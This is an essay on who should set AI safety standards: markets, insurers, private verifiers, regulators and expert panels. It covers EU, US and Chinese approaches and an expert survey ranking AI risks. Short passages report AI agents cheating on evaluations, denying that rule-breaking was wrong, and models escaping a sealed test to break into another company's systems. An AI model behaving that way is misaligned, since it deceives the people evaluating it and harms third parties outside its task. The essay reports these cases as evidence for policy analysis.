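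Published comparisons let buyers see how products differ without waiting for an agreed pass mark. Transluce, for example, compared how AI systems treat users in a mental-health crisis. Testers could also compare how often AI agents cheat, meaning they complete a task by unauthorised means, such as searching the internet for the solution.

Buyers would struggle to detect cheating on their own, and a model's capability is a poor guide to whether it cheats. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that it found cheating in every one of its capability tests. CyberScoop reports that more capable models were no more likely to cheat. When a user challenged them, fewer than half of the models admitted that breaking the rules was wrong, so asking the model doesn't help much either.

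A published ranking can put pressure on the worst performers without any new rule. But its test scenarios may not resemble a particular buyer's work, and developers can train their models to do well on a known test. A tester that also sells safety services benefits when buyers worry. A ranking is stronger evidence if a second tester, which uses different scenarios and doesn't sell safety services, ranks the models similarly.

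### What made Underwriters Laboratories work

Advocates of private certification often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American product-testing organisation. It began in 1894, when William Merrill, an electrical engineer, started testing electrical products in Chicago with the backing of fire insurers. Electric lighting was new, faulty installations were causing fires, and insurers could not easily tell good equipment from bad. UL wrote tests, examined samples and let products that passed carry its label. Its inspectors also visited factories to check that the goods on sale matched the samples.

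The insurers that sponsored Underwriters Laboratories (UL) had to pay for fires, so they had little reason to want an easy test. Fires were also common and left evidence, so UL could learn which tests had missed a hazard. A lamp did not change after it passed. UL did not depend on shoppers reading labels, because insurers asked for approved equipment and local authorities wrote privately drafted electrical codes into law.

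AI certifiers have only some of these advantages. AIUC has money at stake, as the fire insurers did, but it has few past losses to learn from. Developers update their models after a certifier has tested them, and an agent may behave differently once a customer connects it to new tools or data. Quarterly testing helps with the updates, but it helps less with customers' changes unless the certifier tests each important combination of tools and data.

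### Governments licensing private verifiers

UL's later history points to a compromise. Since 1988 the US workplace safety regulator has formally recognised private laboratories, UL among them, which compete to certify equipment for use at work. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed something similar for AI in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme:

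1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve that outcome.
3. AI companies must buy the services of one of these regulators, but may choose which.
4. The government checks the private regulators' results and withdraws the licence of any that fail.

Competition is supposed to produce cheaper and better methods, while elected officials still set the goal. For the distress detector, a legislature would decide how many missed cases it could accept for each false alarm, and rival regulators would look for the best way to meet that target.

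The nonprofit Fathom promotes a version that relies more on rewards. It calls the private bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026) summarises three reasons that Shana Mansbach of Fathom gave for a company to seek verification: clearer liability, access to insurance and an advantage with buyers. Fathom also paid for Allen's paper, which recommends IVOs.

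California adopted the idea on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813, which sets criteria for designating IVOs. The State Senate describes the law as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. In an analysis for the State Assembly, legislative staff described IVOs as "super-auditors" able to judge whether a system exceeds the legal minimum. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out the audits it covers. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they could add a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

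It is unclear what a company gains from verification in California. Before the signing, Allen wrote that SB 813 would protect certified systems from some liability, but neither Xinhua nor CIO Dive mentions this protection in its report on the signed law. If the law lacks it, demand for verification will have to come mainly from buyers and insurers.

Elsewhere in the United States, legislators have combined private checking with public authority in different ways:

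| Place | Status | Role of private verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Signed in June 2026 | Voluntary pilot with up to five licensed IVOs from July 2027; courts give verification some weight as evidence |
| Virginia | Enacted in 2026 | Officials study whether IVOs would work |
| Ohio | In committee in August 2026 | Verification would create a presumption against liability |
| Illinois | Signed in July 2026 | Large frontier developers must hire independent auditors |
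| US Congress | FRONTIER Act introduced in July 2026 | Competing verifiers would assess frontier models |

Fathom (2026) welcomed the federal bill as the most complete framework so far. Illinois comes closest to the compulsory part of Hadfield and Clark's scheme, because developers there must pay for an audit. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls this requirement a first for a state AI law. Allen criticises Illinois for not licensing auditors or setting standards for their independence. The second criticism looks mistaken, because DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, describes provisions on auditors' independence, experience and access to materials.

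None of these arrangements has run long enough to show whether verifiers make AI safer. Connecticut's pilot has not begun, and most of the Illinois law takes effect in January 2027.

### Objections and replies

Market pressure is weak when buyers cannot see what they are buying. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that if customers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, they won't pay extra for a good one, and sellers of good cars leave the market. The same could happen with safe AI. Defenders of market standards reply that people don't test their own kettles because they can rely on a trusted label. But the label must describe the product in use. Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that the standard does not define "AI agent", so a vendor can choose which agent to certify and with which tools. A customer may then buy something the auditor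 never examined. Zeltser suggests asking exactly which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, but a large bank can do this more easily than a small shop.

A second difficulty is that many victims are not customers. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped a sealed test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI to cancel and so, as Allen observes, little explicit leverage. Liability law is the usual answer, because it can make a developer pay strangers as well as customers. But it works only if the victim can identify the developer, prove the cause and afford to sue, and if the developer has enough money to pay.

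Insurers also struggle with rare disasters. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million to an AI failure. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, the total will usually fall within about $20 million of that figure, so the insurer can set a price. If instead the companies all use the same model and a single fault would hit every one of them, the expected loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other.

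Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions and identified this dependence on a few models as the clearest new limit on what insurers can cover. One proposed solution copies the insurance system for nuclear power, in which operators carry the first layer of insurance, the industry shares a second, and the government backs both. An industry report that Allen cites suggests about $500 million for the first layer of an AI scheme and tens of billions for the second. Such a scheme might compensate victims, but it would also remove some of insurers' reason to demand safety by moving the largest risks to the public.

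Companies may also shop for a lenient certifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, firms that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them and could take their business elsewhere. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil expects the same problem with AI verifiers. The worry also applies to AIUC-1, because the vendor picks its auditor. AIUC itself writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Its founders answer that losses on certified agents would hurt their business.

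Allen argues that IVOs would differ from rating agencies because governments would license them, and because bills such as Ohio's would bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they verify. US financial regulators had officially recognised certain rating agencies since 1975, and many rules gave their ratings legal force, so his claim that the agencies had no supervisor isn't quite right. This recognition did not prevent lenient ratings, and may have made them more valuable. A licence helps only if the government tests the verifiers' work and is willing to shut one down, and it needs its own experts to do this.

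Finally, competition rewards haste. A developer that delays a release for more testing loses customers now, while the harm it avoids might never have happened or might have fallen on somebody else. Large buyers can offset this by refusing products without evidence of testing. Developers can also agree on a common minimum, so that none loses by being careful. Such an agreement is sensible, but it limits competition and needs an industry body or a regulator to enforce it.

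### Which harms suit market-led standards

Markets set standards best when the buyer bears the loss, failures are frequent enough to measure, and someone can trace each failure to a product. They work poorly when one failure affects everybody at once or harms people who never chose the product.

| Harm | Who bears most of the loss | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| An agent corrupts a business customer's files | The customer, who can change supplier | Good |
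| A mortgage-screening model becomes less accurate | The lender, but also applicants it wrongly refuses | Good for the lender, poor for applicants |
| A chatbot responds badly to a person in distress | The user and the user's family | Mixed |
| Somebody makes a fake intimate image | A person who may never have used the product | Poor |
| A fault in one model disrupts thousands of firms | Many firms and their customers at the same time | Poor without a public backstop |
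| AI escapes control or helps to cause mass casualties | The public | Very poor |

The chatbot case is mixed because the people at risk are customers but cannot compare products on safety. A person in crisis will not look up how often a chatbot misses indirect signs of distress. A school can demand test results before it buys, and an insurer can refuse cover without them. When someone uses a free chatbot at home, the main market pressure on the company is the threat of a lawsuit, which a family can usually bring only after the harm.

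## The case for letting regulators set standards

The market does little to protect people from fake nude images of themselves, because companies that sell "nudification" apps have no reason to adopt a voluntary standard against the images their customers pay for. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed into law in July, prohibits the sale of AI systems intended to make realistic sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, also covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

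People who want regulators to set standards have in mind cases like nudification apps. An expert panel can warn about these apps and an insurer can refuse to cover them, but the seller can carry on without the approval of either. Only a public authority can force an unwilling company to comply, and only a public authority answers to voters for the standards it sets.

### What compulsion adds

Compulsion also matters for ordinary companies that bear too little of the harm they cause. The developer in the earlier liability example could prevent $2 million of expected loss a year by spending $1 million, but it declined because its contracts left it only $100,000 of the benefit. Suppose the law now requires the safeguard. If *q* is the yearly chance that officials catch a company without it, and *F* is the fine, the developer should buy the safeguard when

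*B* < *s*(*p₀* − *p₁*)*L* + *qF*

The expected fine, *qF*, has to make up the missing $900,000. If officials catch one offender in ten each year, a fine of just over $9 million is enough. If they catch one in a hundred, it has to be more than $90 million. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for most breaches of its duties on high-risk systems. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so one with a turnover of €50 million would face at most €1.5 million. That is far too little if officials catch only one offender in ten. A legal duty therefore achieves little without funding for inspectors.

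When every seller has to run the same tests, a developer that delays a release to run them doesn't lose customers to a rival that skips them.

The argument about voters applies to value judgements. For the distress detector, somebody has to decide whether missing one person in danger is 200 times as bad as raising one false alarm. An insurer would probably base that decision on the cost of claims, and clinicians would apply their own professional ethics. Legislators have no special insight into the right number, but the people who live with it, including those who never bought the product, can vote legislators out.

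### What people say they want

Lundgren and Tallberg (July 2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether the public shares this preference for government. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They recruited at least 2,000 people in each country through online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education.

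The survey included a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random so that researchers can isolate each feature's effect. Respondents saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed at people's safety or at innovation, came from government authorities or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

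Safety had by far the largest effect. Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, or roughly 56% of the time against 44%. They preferred government to technology firms by only about 3 points, and international to national rules by about the same margin.

| Country | Preferred author of the rules |
|---|---|
| China, Germany, United Kingdom, United States | Government |
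| India, South Africa | No significant preference |
| Brazil | Technology firms, slightly |

For AI in the workplace, respondents across all seven countries had no clear preference between government and firms. The preference for government was also 3 to 4 points stronger in later blocks of questions than in the first. This difference is about as large as the average effect, so many people may have had almost no preference when they started. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the results were much the same when they were excluded.

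Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules which match public preferences are more likely to win trust and last. Their results are good evidence that people in most of the countries surveyed want rules that put safety first, and average support for regulating AI at all was also high (5.28 on a seven-point scale). The results are much weaker evidence about who should write the rules, because the survey only offered a choice between governments and technology firms. It didn't test whether people would prefer an expert panel, a standards body or a group of insurers.

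### How Europe turns a law into a standard

For high-risk systems, the AI Act follows the EU's usual approach to product law: legislators set what *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* calls "essential requirements", and standards bodies supply the detail. High-risk systems include, in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. The route from law to standard runs as follows:

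1. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, put a requirement into law. Article 17 of the AI Act, for example, obliges providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system.
2. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks the European standards bodies to write standards that spell out the requirement.
3. A committee drafts them. For AI this is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021.
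4. The draft goes to an "enquiry", in which national standards bodies and other interested parties comment. A formal vote normally follows.
5. The Commission assesses the finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
6. Authorities then presume that a system which follows the cited standard complies with the requirements it covers.

If the standards arrive late or fall short, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself. These also give companies a presumption of compliance. A company that departs from them has to show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

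The European Commission has most of its power at the beginning and end of this process. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials observe JTC 21. They advise on what the law means but have no vote and don't draft. When a standard is finished, officials check whether its wording is clear, its tests are reproducible and it fits the law. Parliament or a member state can still object after citation, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

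The Commission sometimes refuses to accept an existing standard. It concluded that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI within an organisation, could not satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, citing "foundational differences" in what the two texts mean by risk. The standard covers uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act covers harm to other people's health, safety and rights. A company could manage the first kind of risk well and still sell a hiring tool that wrongly rejects qualified applicants. Some companies had already adopted ISO/IEC 42001, so the Commission was requiring something the market had not demanded.

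### Planned and actual dates

The European process is badly behind schedule. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Step | Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Commission asks for standards | None | May 2023, amended June 2025 |
| Standards bodies deliver them | April 2025, later August 2025 | Missed both deadlines |
| First standard, on quality management (EN 18286) | August 2025 | Adopted July 2026, cited 14 October 2026 |
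| Standard on risk management | August 2025 | Draft went to enquiry in May 2026 |
| Standard on logging | August 2025 | Draft went to enquiry in May 2026; publication expected May 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline lists the missed deadlines and the new dates for the duties. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the citation date, and CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18229-1* give the stages of the later drafts.

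Legislators named the late standards as one reason for the postponement. They argued that companies would otherwise have to prove compliance without an agreed technical route, which would be a heavier burden than expected. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amending law took effect, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

CEN and CENELEC had already tried to go faster in October 2025, when they decided to skip the formal vote on a delayed AI standard if its enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "an exceptional and temporary measure". Under it, drafters deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, so a flaw that a consumer group spots in the draft may be published and cited before it is fixed.

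The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the postponement solved very little, and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that its amendments are "more cosmetic than real". Someone who thinks the duties are about right could also object, because people applying for jobs or loans must wait another 16 months for protections that legislators had already agreed on.

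General-purpose models are even further from having harmonised standards. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for any and instead pointed companies to a voluntary code of practice, which does not give them the same presumption of compliance.

### Who sits on the drafting committee

Much of the democratic argument for regulators depends on who writes the detailed rules. Harmonised standards have long covered subjects such as machine safety and the chemicals in toys. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) objects that the AI Act is the first law to use such standards for fundamental rights and fairness. Most people will accept a committee's measurement of how much lead a toy contains, but measurement alone can't determine how much more often a hiring tool may wrongly reject women than men.

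Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, identified 143 participants in JTC 21. Of these, 55% (about 79) represented companies or consultancies, according to *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025). The group told the European Commission (2025) that 16% (about 23) came from academia and 9% (about 13) from civil society. Its report, *Bias baked in* (2025), concludes that corporations are writing the rules for their own products.

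The European Commission cites a different count, from a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025. According to the Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Both counts could be roughly right if some consultants whom the campaigners grouped with industry described themselves as independent. Outsiders can't easily check, because the committee's platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and the Commission holds no official figures on the experts' employers.

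Headcounts are also a crude measure of influence. A large company can pay someone to attend meetings for years, while a charity may send the same person to several committees. The EU tries to compensate by funding groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. The consumer body ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on all standards, including those on AI. These groups have some influence. ANEC says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning, and Small Business Standards leads the working group that produced it. However, small businesses may want lighter duties as much as large ones do.

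The Commission's main defence is that companies must take part because the work requires detailed knowledge of how AI systems are built, and companies will be the main users of the result. That is a good reason to include industry, but not to conceal which members represent it. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* accepts that democracies may delegate to experts, as they do with central banks. It asks whether the experts are free from undue influence, whether their reasoning is sound and inclusive, and whether democratic accountability balances their technical authority. Without the members' affiliations, an outsider can't answer even the first question.

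The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in access to them. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The Commission replied that a draft standard has no legal effect until it is cited, so the 2024 ruling does not extend to the committee's minutes and agendas. The Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), noted that the court had not decided this point.

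The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But the Ombudsman also urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. Europeans can read a standard once it has legal effect, but they may still be unable to find out who argued for a particular sentence in it.

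### The twin-track proposal

Karen Yeung, a legal scholar at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, have proposed that the EU stop sending every standard down the same route. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes their "twin track":

| | Standards bodies draft | Commission presides over drafting |
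|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Making products work together, or minimum health and safety | Handling conflicts between providers and the people their products affect |
| Output | Harmonised standard | Common specification |
| Why this route | Agreement is mostly technical | The subject attracts serious political disagreement |

Yeung and Shaw accept that the present system works well for the subjects in the middle column. They object that, on politically contested subjects, well-resourced companies can shape the text in their favor while people whose rights are at stake have little say. If the Commission presided, it could hold the discussion in public, and voters would at least know which institution to blame.

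Sorting the standards is hard because many AI standards mix engineering and politics. The choice of which events an AI system automatically records, for example, may determine whether a rejected job applicant can later prove discrimination, even though logging looks like a technical subject. If all such standards went to the Commission, little would be left for the other track. Yeung and Shaw themselves ask for further work on the criteria.

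The Commission would also need many more people. About a dozen officials took part in its February 2025 review of all the draft AI standards, and they evidently knew enough to find problems with the standards' level of detail, scope and fit with one another. Writing a reproducible test for a hiring tool takes much more work than criticising one, and the Commission would probably turn to some of the same outside experts. They would work under different rules, however, and the Commission could make them declare their interests.

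Two missed deadlines gave the European Commission legal grounds to write common specifications, and Yeung saw the second as its opportunity to do so. In February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning any, although it might issue guidance and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### The United States and China

The United States has shown that a government can hold back a model without any published product standard. A June 2026 executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement and called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions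 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

This was a direct use of the power to bind, and it worked within days. No expert panel or insurer could have done the same. But an order to withdraw a model is a poor substitute for a standard, because it doesn't by itself set out what other developers must test or what results they must achieve. Voters also find it harder to judge than a rule they can read. A licensing law could require officials to publish their criteria, give reasons and face appeals. The order disclaims a licence, so it also avoids setting up those safeguards.

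China has written requirements for AI, many of them numerical. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment. In February 2024 TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee under state supervision, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which tells companies what to check. A provider must build two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions its model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. When tested, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions from the first bank and no more than 5% of those from the second. The document became the basis for a national standard that took effect in November 2025. A separate, compulsory standard on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect two months earlier.

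No US authority has set pass marks like these for how chatbots respond to users in distress. Under them, a model fails if it refuses too little or too much. Yet the first category of risk on TC260's list is content that violates "core socialist values", so a model can fail for discussing politics too freely. Companies take part in the committee's work, but the state decides what counts as harm, and Chinese citizens cannot vote the government out.

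In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, the preference for government over technology firms was strongest in China. This could reflect real confidence in the state, though respondents may also have been careful about criticising their government. Either way, China has a regulator with clear authority and fast, measurable standards, but lacks the accountability that the democratic argument relies on.

### Delay, expertise and reversal

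Critics of regulation often use the European delays as proof that governments are too slow for AI. Almost three and a half years passed between the Commission's first request and the citation of one standard. By comparison, the private standard AIUC-1 went from public launch to a joint certification with America's main accountants' body in about 15 months.

Most of Europe's delay, though, arose in a committee of experts that works by consensus. The regulator asked for standards and waited, which weakens the case that experts would move faster if officials stepped aside. The twenty years that cyber insurance took to develop suggest that markets can be slow too. Regulators can act quickly when they don't need a technical consensus first. The EU's ban on nudification systems began to apply less than five months after the law was signed.

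If missing standards postpone legal duties, companies with people on the drafting committee can benefit when the committee falls behind. There is no evidence that anyone stalled on purpose, and the difficulty of the subject is enough to explain a long delay. Still, legislators could remove the incentive to delay by setting a date on which common specifications would apply if the standards were not ready.

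Regulators' limited expertise is a more serious weakness. Roberts and Ziosi argue that formal standards bodies should concentrate on well-established, "trailing-edge" problems and work with more agile institutions that write technical specifications for "leading-edge" ones. A similar division of work would suit a regulator. Officials could require developers to test for a danger and set the acceptable level of risk, while specialists kept the test up to date. The regulator would still need enough expertise to notice a weak test, though it could at least demand the developers' data.

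Political reversal is the risk of government regulation that markets and expert panels avoid most easily, because an election would not change an insurer's contract or an expert committee's standard. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and seventeen months later his administration was seeking access to models before their release.

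Some reversals are a sign that accountability is working. If voters elect a government that promises lighter rules, they should get them, and the public cannot correct a standard that no election can change. Reversals do harm when companies can't tell which rules will apply by the time they finish a product. Legislation gives companies more warning than executive orders do, because legislators must vote publicly to change it. The EU could not move the AI Act's deadlines until its Parliament and national governments agreed. Even so, companies that had prepared for August 2026 learned only that summer that they had until December 2027.

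## How expert panels rank AI risks

Whoever writes the rules for AI has to decide which risks to deal with first. The Singapore Consensus lists urgent research topics without ranking them, but some expert panels do rank risks, with scores to two decimal places. Those scores depend heavily on choices the organisers make before any expert answers, such as how to word the question and whom to invite.

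### The Delphi method, step by step

When experts meet to form a joint judgement, senior and confident people tend to sway everyone else, so the Delphi method keeps the experts apart. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer used it at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in the early 1950s to ask seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut US arms production by a given amount.

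The study of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran as follows in late 2025:

1. The researchers recruited people with at least two years of relevant work, or at least three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk. They invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of these took part. Others nominated themselves on a public form or came through professional networks.
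2. They took a list of 24 risks from an existing catalogue, which had sorted 1,725 entries from 74 earlier frameworks.
3. In September, each expert chose the risks they knew about. For each one they rated how severe the harm could be, who was vulnerable and who should deal with it, and they could add written reasons.
4. In October, the researchers showed the experts how the group had answered, along with anonymous comments, and let them revise their ratings.
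5. In November, they repeated this with the October answers. In all, 214 of the 272 completed all three rounds.

For the risk that AI systems pursue goals of their own, the feedback included a summary written by an AI model and a list of individual comments. One expert thought no AI tool was yet advanced enough to create its own goals. Another expected substantial harm from systems that misinterpret what people want. Experts who had overlooked either argument could then consider it. The exchange can also correct misreadings of a definition that would otherwise look like real disagreement.

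It is harder to tell why experts change their answers. An expert may move towards the group because of a good argument, or because holding an outlying view is uncomfortable even when answers are anonymous. The survey in this study also filled in each expert's earlier answers, which saved them time but means that an unchanged answer could reflect either conviction or haste.

### How 100 points become a score

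The main question in MIT FutureTech's study was "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a given risk over the next five years, according to the group's *severity likelihood heatmap*. Experts answered by dividing 100 points among five levels.

They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

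MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains how the points become a single score, which is the sum of each level's number multiplied by the probability the expert gave that level. The table shows the calculation for one possible answer.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Points | Level × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
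| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | 20 | 0.4 |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | 30 | 0.9 |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | 20 | 0.8 |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | 20 | 1.0 |
| Total | | | 100 | 3.2 |

The full scale has eight more columns, for harms such as loss of privacy and damage to democratic norms.

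This expert's mean severity is 3.2, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. A second expert who puts 80 points on "substantial" and 20 on "severe" also has a mean of 3.2, but gives catastrophe no chance. The mean treats every step up the scale as equally large, even though level 3 stops at 99 casualties and level 4 runs to a million deaths. A government that mainly wants to prevent disasters should therefore look at the chance of catastrophe, which the researchers report separately.

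### What the 272 experts concluded

These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations | Experts naming it among their top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | Outside the top five |
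| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% | Outside the top five |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or hacking, that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to get ahead.

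First and fifth place differ by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the intervals for the chance of catastrophe all overlap. Those intervals measure only how much the averages might shift with a different sample of similar experts, not how wrong the experts as a group might be.

The ranking also depends on the measure used. False information ranks fifth by mean severity, but by chance of catastrophe it falls below AI systems pursuing their own goals (about 17%) and governance failure (about 14%). The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Delphi findings*, an interactive page of the results, sorts by chance of catastrophe by default, so its top five differs from the paper's.

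The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. This result is easy to misread as a forecast of mass death, because a loss of $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, also counts as a catastrophe. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after a pilot test with six experts, because estimates already put some yearly damage above $10 billion, and the panel would have been forecasting some catastrophes that had already happened. The change left a gap, since a loss of $50 billion is neither "severe" nor "catastrophic".

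The 18 risks overlap and can contribute to one another, so the figures do not imply that disaster is nearly certain. For example, an attack with a virus that AI helped to design could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", and a race between developers might have contributed to it. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The researchers did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn against inferring one from the results.

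Mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk. The chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from about 21.5% to 12%, and the chance from competitive dynamics fell by more than half, to 7%. The chance stayed above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

The study can't establish that competitive dynamics is the easiest of the top risks to reduce, though its results may suggest this. The researchers deliberately left "pragmatic mitigations" vague, so one expert may have pictured voluntary testing and another a licensing law. High probabilities also have more room to fall than low ones.

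### Who should act, and what counts as agreement

The panel held general-purpose AI developers and governance actors most responsible, with median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 on nearly every risk. It rated people affected by AI they don't use themselves, such as rejected job applicants, among the most vulnerable, but usually gave them only 2 or 3 for responsibility. Many panellists thought it unfair and ineffective to expect the public to fix problems that others had created. One dissenter compared general-purpose AI to a knife, arguing that if the law blames manufacturers for knife crime, they will end up making blunt knives.

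The responsibility rating combined whether an actor ought to deal with the risk, whether it can, and whether it helps to cause the harm. A regulator may have a clear duty to prevent cyberattacks but little ability to do so and no part in causing them. Readers can't tell from a median of 5 which of the three the experts had in mind, so the median is a weak basis for deciding who should write a standard.

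For these ratings, the researchers counted the panel as agreeing if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. A supplement to the paper gives the second figure as 50%. For example, if 11 of 20 experts rate a developer's responsibility 5, seven rate it 4 and two rate it 2, the median is 5, with 90% of answers within one point of it and 55% exactly on it. The panel would count as agreeing only under the supplement's rule.

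Agreement was much more common at the extremes. The panel agreed in 81% of the cases where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". A government can be fairly confident about whom these experts see as most vulnerable, and much less confident about their view of anyone in the middle. The severity scores have no similar rule for determining agreement, because each expert gave a spread of probabilities instead of a single rating. The top five is based on averages, which don't show whether the experts agreed.

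### Who answered, and what they were not asked

Many of the panel's members were self-selected. Of the invitees the researchers could track, four in five declined or didn't reply, and other people volunteered. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to answer three rounds of questions about its dangers. The experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, and someone who has spent years studying a risk may think it more serious than an outsider would. The panelists were specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions.

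The panel's members came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America. Two were from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean. Of the 227 who named a type of employer, 156 worked at universities or other research organisations, 12 in government and nine at companies that build the most advanced AI. The panel said that developers and governments should deal with the risks, so it was mostly assigning the work to other people. Its judgement may still be right, but a panel with more developers and officials might have said more about what those groups could realistically do.

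Some risks also had far fewer raters than others. As many as 163 experts claimed expertise in AI's lack of transparency, compared with only 34 in environmental harm. Environmental harm is one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations, but that result comes from a small group of raters.

The panelists did not rate particular remedies, which is the biggest gap for anyone setting priorities. A severe risk that nobody knows how to reduce may deserve less of the budget than a moderate one with a cheap solution.

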